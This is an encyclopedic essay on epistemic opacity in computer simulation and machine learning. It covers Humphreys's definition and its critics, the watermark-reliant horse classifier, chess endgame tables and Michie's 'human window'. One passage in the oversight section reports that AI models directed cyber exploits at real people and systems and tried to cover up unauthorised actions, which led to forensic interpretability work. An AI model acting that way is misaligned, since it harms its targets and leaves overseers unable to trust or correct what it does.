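# Epistemic opacity and transparency in machine-learning systems: what a human must understand to oversee them

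## What opacity, transparency and intellectual oversight mean

Epistemic opacity is a person's lack of knowledge or understanding of the parts of a process that matter for explaining and judging its results. Philosophers of science coined the term for computer simulations, and it now comes up most often in discussions of machine learning. For example, the developer of a trained neural network can read every number in it but often cannot say why it gave a particular answer.

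A well-known case involves an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs by what is in them. The model performed strongly, including on horses. Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* recounts that researchers then found it was identifying horse pictures by a copyright watermark that many of them carried, not by the animal. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, the model no longer classified a picture as a horse once the watermark was removed, and its answer for a picture of a car changed to horse when the watermark was pasted on. Nothing about the model was hidden from its developers, who could have read all of its numbers on the first day, but none of those numbers was labelled as representing the watermark.

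### Rules, weights and training

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. In the older kind of artificial intelligence, people wrote the system's knowledge into the program by hand, often as if-then rules. A junk-mail filter of this kind might contain the rule "if the message mentions a lottery and the sender is not in the address book, move it to the junk folder". Someone who wonders why a message was moved can read the rule and disagree with it.

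Machine-learning developers work differently. They choose a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers in it, and an automatic procedure sets those numbers from examples. The calculation with its numbers filled in is the trained model. In a neural network most of the adjustable numbers are weights. The network consists of simple units in layers, and each unit takes in the numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by its own weight, and adds up the products:

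w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each unit then adds a constant to its total, applies a simple fixed function (one that turns negative numbers into zero, for instance) and passes the result on. A deep neural network has many layers of these units.

Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure feeds in an example, such as a message that a person has marked as junk, and compares the network's output with the right answer. It then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After many repetitions, the outputs are mostly right. Nobody wrote a rule for identifying junk or picked the value of any single weight.

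A person can interpret the learned weights of a single unit with a handful of inputs. If the weight on the word "lottery" is 2.1 and the weight on "known sender" is −3, then "lottery" fairly clearly pushes a message towards the junk folder and "known sender" helps keep it out. A weight deep inside a layered network is harder to interpret because it multiplies a number that is itself a mixture of mixtures of the original inputs, and nobody gave that number a name or a meaning. Even from the exact weight, a reader learns only how strongly one unnamed quantity affects another. Size adds a somewhat different problem, since reading a trillion weights at one per second would take over 30,000 years.

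Seeing a system is different from understanding it, and the usual name for the problem, "black box", blurs the difference. Mihály Héder, who works on the philosophy of technology, traces the name in this field to Frank Rosenblatt, who used it in 1957 for a single artificial neuron. Héder asks why anyone should call a thing a black box when every detail of it is open to inspection. He answers that the human investigator still has to understand it, which is why he prefers the term *epistemic* opacity.

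Programmers face a milder version of this problem with compiled programs. A compiler turns the source code a person wrote into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that specifies everything the program does but that hardly anyone can follow. Elhage and colleagues, quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), compare studying language models to turning binaries back into readable source code. The comparison may be too hopeful, because a trained network, unlike a compiled binary, never had source code to recover.

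Researchers disagree about how far this ignorance extends today. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the research page of the AI company Anthropic's interpretability team, opens by saying that nobody really knows how large language models (networks trained on huge amounts of text) work internally. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most of the individual neurons, or units, even in models with trillions of parameters. If that holds up, it is a large change. But Cammarata reached this view after many months of studying neurons and the connections between them, so the understanding came from research on the weights, not just from having them. Knowing what most of the neurons do also isn't the same as knowing why the network gave a particular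 answer.

### Intellectual oversight and the power to stop

Explainable AI develops methods for making such systems understandable. Standard descriptions of the field say these methods give people "intellectual oversight" of AI algorithms, which is the ability to examine and assess why a system produces its outputs. Héder uses the phrase to describe a historical change. In the 1980s, computing power was scarce, so developers built AI from hand-designed data structures and logic. They could keep the results under their intellectual oversight, or at least knew that they could inspect the system's inner workings. Héder also ties understanding to prediction, because someone with a simpler but faithful stand-in for a model can work out how the model would treat an imagined input before receiving it.

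The power to stop or overrule a system is different from understanding it. An operator of the horse classifier could have switched it off at any time but had no reason to, because the labels were correct. Someone who watched only the outputs would have noticed the fault once the model was given pictures of horses without a watermark, or of other things with one, and by then people might have been relying on wrong labels for some time. Conversely, an outside researcher might work out exactly why a bank's model rejects certain applicants but have no authority to change it.

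AI companies can control their models without understanding them very well. A company that trained a model, runs it and can withdraw it at will has about as much control over it as anyone could have. Yet Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a growing need at Anthropic for "forensic investigation" and root-cause analysis, because its own model, Claude, and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's researchers often had to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of the situation drove its decision.

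Understanding may matter most after a failure of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), in its 2026 revision, reports the philosopher Ramón Alvarado's view that opacity matters more when someone is trying to learn how a device fails than when they want to know how it works. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, contrasts large language models with aircraft. After a crash, investigators use flight recorders and reassembled wreckage to work out the cause. With a language model, Schliesser argues, neither users nor engineers can follow the steps to an output as it happens, and it is not obvious that they always could afterwards, so people learn less from each mistake. Schliesser's further claim that language models have no equivalent of the flight recorder seems a little strong.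 Engineers who run a model can log every number it computes, though they have no easy way to read the log, and Lindsey's team does reconstruct causes after the fact.

### Transparency and disclosure

In everyday talk about companies and governments, transparency means that an organisation publishes its documents, code or data. Disclosure is a better word for this. Epistemic transparency is the opposite of epistemic opacity. A system is epistemically transparent to a person who knows and understands the elements of it that matter for explaining and judging what it does. Disclosure can help a person reach that understanding but does not guarantee it.

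Several companies, for example, let anyone download the weights of their large language models. This is very thorough disclosure, but a person who downloads the weights is in the same position as the developer at the start of this section, able to read everything but understanding little of it. A lender's secret ten-line scoring rule is the reverse case. The lender's analysts may know the rule by heart, so it is fully transparent to them, while applicants have never seen it and don't know how it scores them.

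*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* lists several reasons why people who are owed an explanation may not get one, and disclosure helps with some more than others. Some institutions don't say that they use an AI system, or how it works, and publishing that information solves the problem. Some people are given an explanation but lack the expert knowledge to follow it, so they need teaching or a different explanation. Even the best-trained experts may be unable to understand some machine-learning models, and publishing such a model gives them at most a starting point.

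Anthropic's recent *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a good example of disclosure on its own. It gives figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees the actions of its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. Governments and the public can use these figures to follow what is going on inside the company, but nobody could use them to find out why one of its models gave the answer it did.

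Disclosure still matters. In *AI and the Value of Transparency*, Walmsley separates an epistemic side of the demand for transparency from an ethical and legal side, which became prominent as AI systems began to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or parole. A person refused parole has a strong claim to know that a machine played a part in the decision, and the authorities can meet that claim by telling them. Somebody must also be able to investigate whether the machine's output rested on good grounds.

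### Where the notion came from

The term "epistemic opacity" goes back to Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), a philosopher of science at the University of Virginia who wrote about computer simulation. A simulation is usually a program that traces step by step how a model of a system changes over time, often because nobody can solve the model's equations with pen and paper. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, gives the example of scientists using a climate simulation to conclude that the average sea level will rise by 0.44 metres over some period. That figure depends on far more arithmetic than a person could ever check. Beisbart traces Humphreys's thinking about opacity to 1994 and quotes from his 2004 book, *Extending Ourselves*. There, Humphreys called the relation between a simulation's initial and final states epistemically opaque because nobody can directly inspect and verify most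 of the steps between them.

The fuller statement came in Humphreys (2008), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, printed in *Synthese* in 2009. Humphreys was replying to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. He wrote that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Earlier philosophers had assumed that the people who produce scientific knowledge can also go through the reasoning behind it. In Humphreys's account, this stopped being true in the 1940s, when scientists began using electronic computers to run calculations whose details no human could follow. The paper also gives the definition of opacity from which most later writers start, and distinguishes ordinary opacity from essential opacity, which people cannot remove because of the kind of beings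 they are.

The general idea is older than computers. In another essay, *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Schliesser finds it in Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that the number of people whose work supplies one ordinary labourer "exceeds all computation". But Charles Babbage modelled his calculating engine on teams of human calculators whose work a master mathematician could in principle check at each step. Schliesser suggests this helps explain why opacity was not a central theme in computing from the start.

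An essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) also credits Humphreys with seeing, about thirty years ago, that debates about Monte Carlo simulations might bear on neural networks, then called connectionist models. Monte Carlo simulations use random numbers to work out the properties of a mathematical model. Physicists used some that were in practice impossible to follow, so a network's inscrutability need not be an objection to its usefulness.

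Later writers were more worried. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on opacity in machine-learning algorithms, which *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* calls incredibly influential, distinguished three kinds of opacity, one of them close to Humphreys's. Héder (2020), in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, described the opacity of self-driving cars as a barrier between engineers and their own creation, which persists even though they can know the software "down to the last bit". Héder argues that the designers have a good deal of power over such a car, but never enough control to simply code a moral theory into its behaviour. Philosophers of science have since returned to the term and applied it to AI used in science. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, calls many of the AI applications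 that scientists now use essentially opaque.

Engineers were working on the problem at the same time, mostly without using the philosophers' terms. According to BIFOLD, the American defence research agency DARPA launched its explainable AI programme in 2015 to help users understand AI systems better, trust them more and control them more effectively. In the same year, researchers in Berlin developed layer-wise relevance propagation, an early method for explaining the decisions of neural networks.

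The meaning of "opacity" changed slightly when the term was extended from simulations to trained networks. Climate scientists write down their model's equations and can defend each one, but they cannot follow the calculation. Nobody wrote down equations for what makes a picture a picture of a horse, so a person examining a trained network may understand neither the calculation nor the rule it follows, if there is one.

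## Defining epistemic opacity

In Humphreys's 2009 definition, slightly simplified, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know every epistemically relevant element of the process at that time. Whether a neural network counts as opaque depends a good deal on how one interprets the parts of this definition.

Under the "not every" wording, a process is opaque to someone who knows 999 of its 1,000 relevant elements, just as it is to someone who knows none, although Humphreys remarks in a footnote that readers can define partial and full opacity for themselves. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) still uses his 2004 wording, which refers only to most of the steps, to argue that simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy are opaque.

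A *process* is something that happens over time. Humphreys insists that a file of code is not a simulation until a computer runs it. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (San Pedro, 2024) concludes that only the process of working through algorithms, equations and theorems can be opaque, not the objects themselves. Strictly speaking, then, a file of weights is neither opaque nor transparent. Those terms apply to the training that produced the file and to the calculations a computer makes with it.

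Because the definition includes an *agent X*, a process is opaque only relative to someone. A junk-mail filter can be opaque to the person whose mail it sorts but not to its programmer. But Humphreys often calls simulations opaque without saying to whom. Beisbart suggests reading "opaque" in such remarks as "opaque to a human being", or to a scientist of average ability.

The definition includes a *time t* because people learn. San Pedro speaks of a person's "state of knowledge", which may improve until nothing relevant is missing. A process that was opaque to someone in March could then be transparent to them in June.

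The hardest part of the definition is the phrase *epistemically relevant elements*. Humphreys writes only that relevance depends on the kind of process. In his example of a mathematical proof, one reader regards a step as part of the justification and another finds it trivial enough to leave out. Carlos Zednik later tied relevance to the task of the person asking.

### What "given the nature of X" rules out

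A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X, in Humphreys's stronger sense, if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. The definition does not refer to a particular time, because learning more would not help. A lender's secret scoring rule is opaque to applicants but not essentially opaque, because they would understand it if they saw it. By contrast, Beisbart mentions climate models that simulate 400 years in thirty-minute steps, or about seven million steps, each involving a great many calculations. Humphreys holds that no human or group of humans could in practice reproduce or understand such a process.

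Whether a process is essentially opaque depends on what "impossible" means. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, point out that philosophers often call something possible if it involves no contradiction. A person could live for a billion years and check sums the whole time without contradiction, so hardly anything would be essentially opaque on that reading. Other readings need a theory of what is essential to being human, or a choice of physical theory. Durán and Formanek settle for a common-sense reading, on which a process is essentially opaque if no human, with a finite mind and acting in finite time and space, could justify its relevant elements.

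This seems to be what Humphreys meant. He calls it "a philosophical fantasy" to appeal to a future computer that calculates everything instantly, or to say that people could in principle work out any simulation without computers. In a later passage that Durán and Formanek quote, he denies that humans can even in principle have "unbounded memory and arbitrarily fast computational speed". So "given the nature of X" rules out the idealised human. It doesn't cover people who only lack training or access, whose opacity is of the weaker kind.

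Julian Newman disputes that opacity is essential and regards it as a symptom of poor software engineering. He argues that a program built from well-designed modules is not opaque, because its structure makes errors easier to find and correct. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering itself creates some opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one layer from people working on another. Newman's argument is reasonable for code that people write but weaker for learned weights, which nobody divided into modules.

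Humphreys writes that if mathematicians found an exact formula that solved a model's equations, the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would disappear. The old step-by-step calculation would still be essentially opaque, because no one could follow it, but scientists would no longer need it.

### Beisbart's dilemma

Beisbart thinks the definition is unclear in two places. One is the word "know". Knowing an element of a computation might mean knowing that it exists, what it is for, what its inputs and outputs were, or whether its result is correct. A person could easily know some of these things without knowing the others.

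The other is relevance. Beisbart argues that no element of a process is relevant to knowledge in itself, because relevance depends on what an investigator wants to find out. But relevance cannot be defined by each agent's interests either, because a person with no interest in how a simulation works would then have no relevant elements to know, and the simulation would be transparent to them.

He adds a dilemma about the size of a process's elements, using the simulation that gives a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres. If the elements are large, such as the state of the model at a given date, they look relevant, but there are few of them and scientists can read their outcomes from the output, so the simulation is not opaque. If the elements are small, such as single additions, nobody could know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Humphreys himself accepts that ignoring detail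 can improve understanding, and scientists often use instruments without knowing much about what goes on inside them.

The second half of the dilemma is less damaging if the elements' relevance is judged against a particular question. Every addition is relevant to whether a result is correct, because one wrong addition can spoil it, but very few are relevant to why the sea rises.

### Surveyability and the four-colour theorem

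Durán and Formanek repair the definition by tying it to correctness. They treat a computation as a justification, an argument that leads from premises through steps to a conclusion, and they take the relevant elements to be its steps. A person may not know these steps for lack of access, perhaps because the machine produces and discards them too fast. Even a person with full access may be unable to check them all against the rules. In their version, a process is epistemically opaque to X at t if, at t, X lacks access to the steps of the justification and cannot survey them all.

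The idea of surveying comes from the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko, who called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand. His example of a proof that isn't surveyable was that of the four-colour theorem. *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) explains that the theorem is easy to state: four colours are enough to colour the regions of any map so that no two adjacent regions have the same colour. It resisted proof for 124 years, until Appel and Haken succeeded in 1976 with what they call an unprecedented use of computers. Their argument needed more than 1,000 small arrangements of regions, and a computer had to show that each was "reducible", which roughly means that no smallest counterexample to the theorem could contain it. A person could follow the overall plan of the proof but could not do all the checking in a reasonable time.

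Durán and Formanek call a justification surveyable if it has finite length and someone can check it in finite time. Taken literally, this condition would admit every computation that stops, so they add that the acceptable length and time depend on the agent. What counts as a single step also depends on what the person already knows, so someone who knows how a half-adder works (a small circuit that adds two binary digits) may treat everything inside it as one step. Durán and Formanek give the example of a programmer who understands a processor's circuits and writes a machine-code program that displays "hello world". This programmer can justify every step, so the process isn't opaque.

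Beisbart accepts that this removes the dilemma. However one divides a climate simulation, nobody can check all of it by hand, because the pieces are either too big or too many. He also accepts that it settles what "knowing" an element means, namely having checked that it is correct.

But Beisbart thinks the repaired definition only restates a familiar problem. In engineering, *verification* means establishing that a program solves its equations correctly. Engineers know they can't do this by hand, so they run the program on problems with known solutions and compare the results. Durán and Formanek could fairly answer that a definition can describe a familiar problem, and they go on to argue that people can be justified in believing results they cannot survey, provided that the process is reliable. Beisbart's other criticism is harder to answer. He objects that they define opacity by the number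 of steps, which is one cause of people's difficulty with simulations, so the definition would miss any other causes.

### Susan, who has checked everything

To show that there are other causes, Beisbart imagines a super-scientist called Susan. She knows all the relevant details of the computations in a simulation and has checked that each computation is correct. Nothing is opaque to her by Durán and Formanek's definition, but Beisbart argues that she may still lack two things.

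Susan may not grasp how the computations are connected. Suppose that a variable v is larger than 1 at some step because, one step earlier, v was larger than 0.8 and two other variables were each larger than 0.1. Susan knows all of these values, but she may not know that the earlier ones are the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to work out what would have happened if things had been different, for instance if one computation had gone wrong in a certain way.

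The point about connections is a little shaky. To check a step, Susan has to apply the program's rule to the values before it, and she could hardly do so without noticing which values produced the result. But she could check all seven million steps and still not know which early feature of the simulated ocean led to the rise in sea level a century later, or how large the rise would have been without it. That is enough for Beisbart's purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the more ordinary example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook and understands very little.

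### Hills on understanding why

Susan lacks understanding, and Beisbart takes his account of it from the philosopher Alison Hills. Let p be an outcome, such as the rise of 0.44 metres, and let q be its explanation. In Hills's account, a person who understands why p is able to:

1. follow another person's explanation of p;
2. explain p in his or her own words;
3. infer p, or that p is likely, from q;
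4. infer a slightly different outcome, p*, from a slightly different explanation, q*;
5. supply q when told that p;
6. supply q* when told that p*.

People who know the explanation can usually manage items 1, 2, 3 and 5. Items 4 and 6 are harder because they require reasoning about cases the simulation did not cover.

Beisbart uses this list to separate knowing why from understanding why. An explanation of the 0.44 metres could describe the electrical states of the hardware, the computations, or the simulated climate itself. Nobody could know the first two in detail. The climate explanation is manageable because it requires only the starting conditions, the model's equations, and good evidence that the program solves those equations closely enough. So climate scientists can know why the outcome arose. But they usually can't work out how the figure would change under a different treatment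 of clouds, or what would have to change for the rise to be 0.32 metres.

An obvious objection is that scientists can change the program and run it again. Climate scientists do this, and Johannes Lenhard has argued that after enough runs they get a feel for how a model behaves. Beisbart replies that the runs use a lot of computing time, so the inference is still difficult, and that the feel is mostly qualitative. A scientist may learn that increasing one variable brings more rain, but not how much more. Beisbart leaves open what opacity would mean if the agent were a human and a computer working together, a question that matters more now that researchers use AI systems to study other AI systems.

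Philosophers disagree about the nature of these abilities. Sullivan argues in *Understanding* that they are the same cognitive abilities people use in ordinary knowledge of facts, not a special kind of practical know-how. This disagreement doesn't affect Beisbart's argument, which depends only on the abilities being necessary for understanding and hard to acquire.

### Opacity as resistance

Beisbart bases his own definition on the ordinary use of "opaque" for things that are hard to see through or hard to understand. He defines the opacity of methods, which include experiments as well as simulations. One application of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose. He assumes that these scientists have set up the method, know the model and the program, and have just used the method for the first time. The method itself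 is opaque to the extent that its typical applications are.

Beisbart's definition makes opacity a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding, whereas Humphreys defined it as a lack of knowledge. A ten-line program that nobody has read is opaque under Humphreys's weaker definition but hardly opaque under Beisbart's, because anyone who tried would understand it. Beisbart's definition also covers cases in which the number of steps isn't the main obstacle. He mentions the Game of Life, which has very simple rules but produces outcomes that are hard to understand.

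The drawback is that the agent is now always an average scientist. Beisbart reasons that whatever is difficult for such people will be difficult for everyone else too. That's plausible, but a credit model that is easy for statisticians to understand may still baffle the loan officer who has to approve its decisions, and Beisbart's definition doesn't account for that difference.

### Degrees and the pendulum

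Opacity comes in degrees in Beisbart's definition. San Pedro argues that it does in Humphreys's as well, although most writers treat it as a yes-or-no property. A person may know more about a process in June than in March, two people may know different amounts about it, and one person may find one process harder to follow than another. In each case, it seems natural to say that the degree of opacity differs. A person can then reduce a process's opacity by learning about it, but only down to a level set by their cognitive limits, which is its essential opacity.

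San Pedro illustrates this with a pendulum of length L that makes an angle θ with the vertical, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its motion follows the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

San Pedro says that standard methods cannot solve this equation, so that a computer has to approximate the motion step by step. (That is slightly too strong, since there is an exact solution in terms of elliptic functions, but few people could follow it with ease.) For small swings, however, sin θ is very close to θ itself. At 10 degrees the two differ by about half a per cent. With θ in place of sin θ, the equation has a simple solution for a pendulum released from rest at an angle θ₀:

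θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t)

A physics student can derive this line by line and see that a longer pendulum swings more slowly. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge has made an opaque process transparent, and that simulations are therefore not *necessarily* opaque to humans.

One could object that the second process is no longer a computer simulation. San Pedro answers that "simulation" can cover the whole activity of choosing, simplifying and solving a model, and that somebody still has to calculate the values of the cosine. He also considers whether the opacity has only moved into the expert's judgement that the approximation is acceptable. The example probably supports a more modest conclusion than his, because the physicist has replaced a hard question with an easier one that has nearly the same answer when the swings are small. At 90 degrees the approximation is too large by more than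 half, and anyone who needs the answer there must go back to the elliptic functions or the computer.

### Logical conditions for transparency

A few logicians have tried to specify exactly when an algorithm is opaque. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, divide an algorithm into input, procedure and output, and call it opaque to a person who lacks a justification for at least one of them. In their example of a face-recognition network, a user may not know which pictures the developers trained it on, may not know what its hidden layers do, or may be sure that two photographs show the same face when the network classifies them as different faces.

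Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023), in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*, put this into a formal logic of evidence and apply it to a program that decides whether a photograph shows a dog. The program considers the shape of the head, the shape of the nose and the length of the whiskers, and a user gives it a picture of a cat whose head happens to be dog-shaped. The program is transparent to the user if three conditions hold together:

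- The user regards it as possible that the picture has just this combination of features.
- For every possible picture, the user has evidence of how the program gets from the features to an answer.
- The user does not disbelieve the answer.

The last condition is strange because it would count a program as opaque to a user who knows exactly why it mistook a cat for a dog, and so rejects its answer, even though that user understands the program. The example also starts from a list of named features, which a trained network does not supply.

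### One classifier under each definition

Suppose a neural network that sorts photographs has come to rely on a watermark, as the horse classifier did. Its developer has all the weights and training pictures but doesn't know about the watermark yet. The network performs a billion multiplications for each photograph, which is modest for such a system but far more than a person could check.

Training and classifying are separate processes. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes the trained network as opaque but the training procedure as transparent, since students in a first course often program it themselves. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats training as opaque too, on the grounds that full access to the learning mechanism does not remove the opacity. Both can be right, because the developer knows the rule that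 changes each weight but cannot say why that rule and these pictures led to reliance on a watermark.

Humphreys's definition gives different results depending on which elements are treated as relevant. If the relevant elements are the multiplications, the process is essentially opaque, and finding out about the watermark changes nothing. If they are the features of a picture that decide the answer, the process may be opaque to the developer at first and much less so after a colleague points out the watermark. In his later work, Humphreys leans towards features. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), he came to describe deep networks as having "representational opacity", and he and Alvarado asked whether some representations that match no familiar concept might be permanently unknowable.

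For Durán and Formanek, the network is opaque because nobody can survey a billion multiplications. But someone who checked them all would find no mistake, even though the network relies on the watermark. Nobody wrote down equations describing horses, so checking the arithmetic shows only that the computer used the weights correctly. This is probably the most serious weakness of their definition for machine learning.

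Under Petrolo and colleagues' conditions, the developer has no justification for the procedure on Monday, because he or she would not include the watermark in a list of features. The output looks fine, however, until the procedure labels a car with a watermark as a horse.

On Beisbart's definition, the network is arguably more opaque than a climate simulation. Climate scientists can at least explain an outcome in terms of the simulated climate, whereas the developer has no comparable description and so lacks even the knowledge of why the network gave its answer. Tuesday's discovery supplies some of that knowledge, along with a little of Hills's fourth ability, since the developer can now predict that removing the watermark will change the answer. Beisbart would still call the method as opaque as before, because he measures the difficulty for scientists who have just run it for the first time.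 San Pedro would say that it has become less opaque to this developer. Some opacity remains, since the developer still can't predict how the network will classify a picture of a horse in snow without a watermark.

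## Why opacity is not the same as complexity

A neural network that performs a billion multiplications for each photograph is both complex and opaque, so it is easy to use the two words as if they meant the same thing. The argument for keeping them apart has two premises:

1. Complexity is a property of a system. People who agree on what to count will get the same figure for its parts or its computing steps, however little they understand about it.
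2. Opacity is a relation between a process and a person. It can decrease when the person learns something, even though nothing in the system has changed.

It follows that complexity and opacity are different, because one can change while the other stays the same. In a similar way, a box weighs 60 kilograms no matter who picks it up, but whether it is too heavy to lift depends on the person. (On Beisbart's definition, opacity would fall only if average scientists in general came to know more.)

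The premises don't show that complexity and opacity ever occur separately; that would take examples. They also don't show that complexity is harmless. It may often be the reason people can't understand a system, just as a box's weight is usually the reason people can't lift it.

### What the measures count

"Complex" can mean at least four things:

- **Number of parts:** how many components a system has, such as lines of code or weights.
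- **Description length:** the length of the shortest program that would produce the thing in question. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a measure of this kind in 1965.
- **Computing steps:** how many basic operations a computer needs to finish a task. Computer scientists often measure the memory it needs as well.
- **Dynamical complexity:** how intricately a system changes over time. Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl, in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, treat three properties as central to it: small differences at the start can grow large, the parts influence each other in loops, and outside conditions affect the result.

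These measures often give different results. The first million digits of π look random and take many steps to compute, but their description length is small because a short program can generate them.

### Simple rules with opaque outcomes

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life (1970) takes place on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead in the next generation. Anyone can learn these rules in a minute, but it is hard to predict from them what a pattern will do. One pattern of five live cells keeps changing for 1,103 generations before it settles down. Conway, who invented the rules, guessed that no pattern could grow forever, and offered $50 to anyone who could prove or disprove this by the end of 1970. A group at the Massachusetts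 Institute of Technology disproved it and won the money with a pattern that endlessly produces smaller ones.

One could object that 1,103 generations on a large grid involve a lot of computing steps, so the Game of Life is complex after all. That is a fair point, but other examples take far fewer steps. Stein and Raidl discuss the logistic map, a formula that biologists use for the size of a population from one generation to the next:

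xₙ₊₁ = r · xₙ · (1 − xₙ)

The logistic map computes each new value from the previous value x as rx(1 − x). With r = 4, a starting value of 0.51 gives 0.53049 after ten steps, and a starting value of 0.52 gives 0.99577. A person can check the thirty operations in each calculation by hand in a few minutes, but would probably still not know why the two results are so far apart.

The results can be explained, however, by writing x as the square of the sine of an angle. Each step of the formula with r = 4 then doubles the angle, so after ten steps any difference between two starting angles is 1,024 times as large. A person who learns this understands why the results differ and can calculate the thousandth value without the 999 before it, even though the map is as sensitive to its starting value as before.

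Some code is opaque even though it is simple by all four measures. The 1999 computer game *Quake III Arena* includes a function of a few lines that calculates 1/√x to within about 0.2 per cent. It takes the bits that store x, reads them as a whole number, halves that number and subtracts the result from 1,597,463,007. It then reads the resulting bits as an ordinary number and makes one small correction. A competent programmer can follow every step and still not know why the function works. It works because the bits of a stored number, read as a whole number, roughly track its logarithm, and halving and negating the logarithm of x gives the logarithm of 1/√x.

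### Two chess programs and the human window

Chess endings allow a closer comparison, because very different programs can play the same ending perfectly. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* describes one approach, in which the program only has to look up the position in a table that lists the best move for every position. A table for king and pawn against king, reported in 1977, had 98,304 entries. Around the same time, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built one with about 4 million entries for king and queen against king and rook.

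The opposite approach is a short program that contains the rules of chess and the principle that whatever is good for one player is bad for the other. It tries every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. This takes a lot of calculation and almost no memory, while the table needs the reverse. Both are simple in terms of description length, because a short program could generate the whole table.

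The table and the search program are both opaque, but in different ways. Van Emden and Vellino use a distinction drawn by the British AI pioneer Donald Michie between programs that people can carry out and programs that people can understand. Someone could print the table like a telephone directory and play perfectly from it without learning why any move was good. The search program is easy to understand and check for mistakes, but people can't carry it out from most positions, because these are many layers of moves and replies from the end and human short-term memory fails after a few.

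*The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) recounts a public test of Thompson's table at a conference in Toronto in 1977. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the queen against the table's rook. Every position they faced was winning for them, but after many attempts they still couldn't win. Chess players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, but the table did so repeatedly. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind this, but the program could give no explanation, and nobody, including Thompson, could tell them more than that the move was in the table.

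The table was opaque to the masters because it didn't explain its moves in terms of goals and threats, not really because of its size. They faced one move at a time, and each came from a single entry. A telephone directory with 4 million entries isn't opaque in this way, because nobody wonders why a particular number is a good one. A search program would hardly have helped, because its full explanation of a move might be a tree of a hundred million positions. Michie and Johnston conclude that people get too little information from a table and too much from a search.

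Michie called the range between these extremes the "human window". People can both understand and carry out a program in this range. One way to build such a program is to replace the table's entries with rules that match a kind of position to a move. Another is to divide the ending into stages, each with a goal such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and to search only as far as the next goal. If there are ten possible moves at every turn, a single search twelve moves deep covers a trillion lines of play, but three searches four moves deep cover only 30,000 in total.

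| Program | Memory | Calculation | Can a person carry it out? | Can a person understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all positions | Very large | Very little | Yes | No |
| Search to the end of the game | Very small | Very large | No | Yes |
| Rules matching kinds of position to moves | Moderate | Moderate | Yes | Yes, if players recognise the kinds |
| Rules matching kinds of position to goals, with short searches | Moderate | Moderate | Yes | Yes |

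The programs in the last two rows are not the simplest in either memory or calculation, so minimizing either one can make a program harder to use or understand.

Michie was mainly worried about industrial systems. In 1975, the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens installed a highly automated steel-rolling mill whose operators could override the computer. According to van Emden and Vellino, the operators couldn't make sense of how the mill behaved under computer control. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working well, and once they had learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they needed to. Michie and Johnston add that output fell below that of plants with traditional controls, and that the new design enclosed the steel strip, so the operators couldn't see it. The enclosure took away one of the operators' main sources of information while adding almost nothing to the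 mill's complexity.

The two accounts differ on whether understandable programs are less efficient. Michie and Johnston argue that designing for efficiency leads to inscrutable programs, so people have to give up some performance to get transparency. Van Emden and Vellino argue that the cheapest computer able to play the ending would run a program from the middle of the range, because tables and full searches each use a lot of one resource. But they admit that this holds only in an idealised market. In the real market, even the cheapest computer can store 4 million entries, so a programmer saves no money by adding concepts. Michie and Johnston's more pessimistic view seems closer to practice, at least for small problems like this one.

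### Large programs that people can follow

Some systems are complex but fairly transparent. Suppose a payroll program has 1,000 modules. Each does one job, such as calculating pension contributions, and comes with a precise statement of its inputs and outputs and good evidence that it works as stated. When an employee asks why her pay fell in April, an accountant traces the change to the pension module and finds that the contribution rate went up. The program has far more parts than a chess search program and takes much longer to describe, but the accountant can explain its output without looking at most of it.

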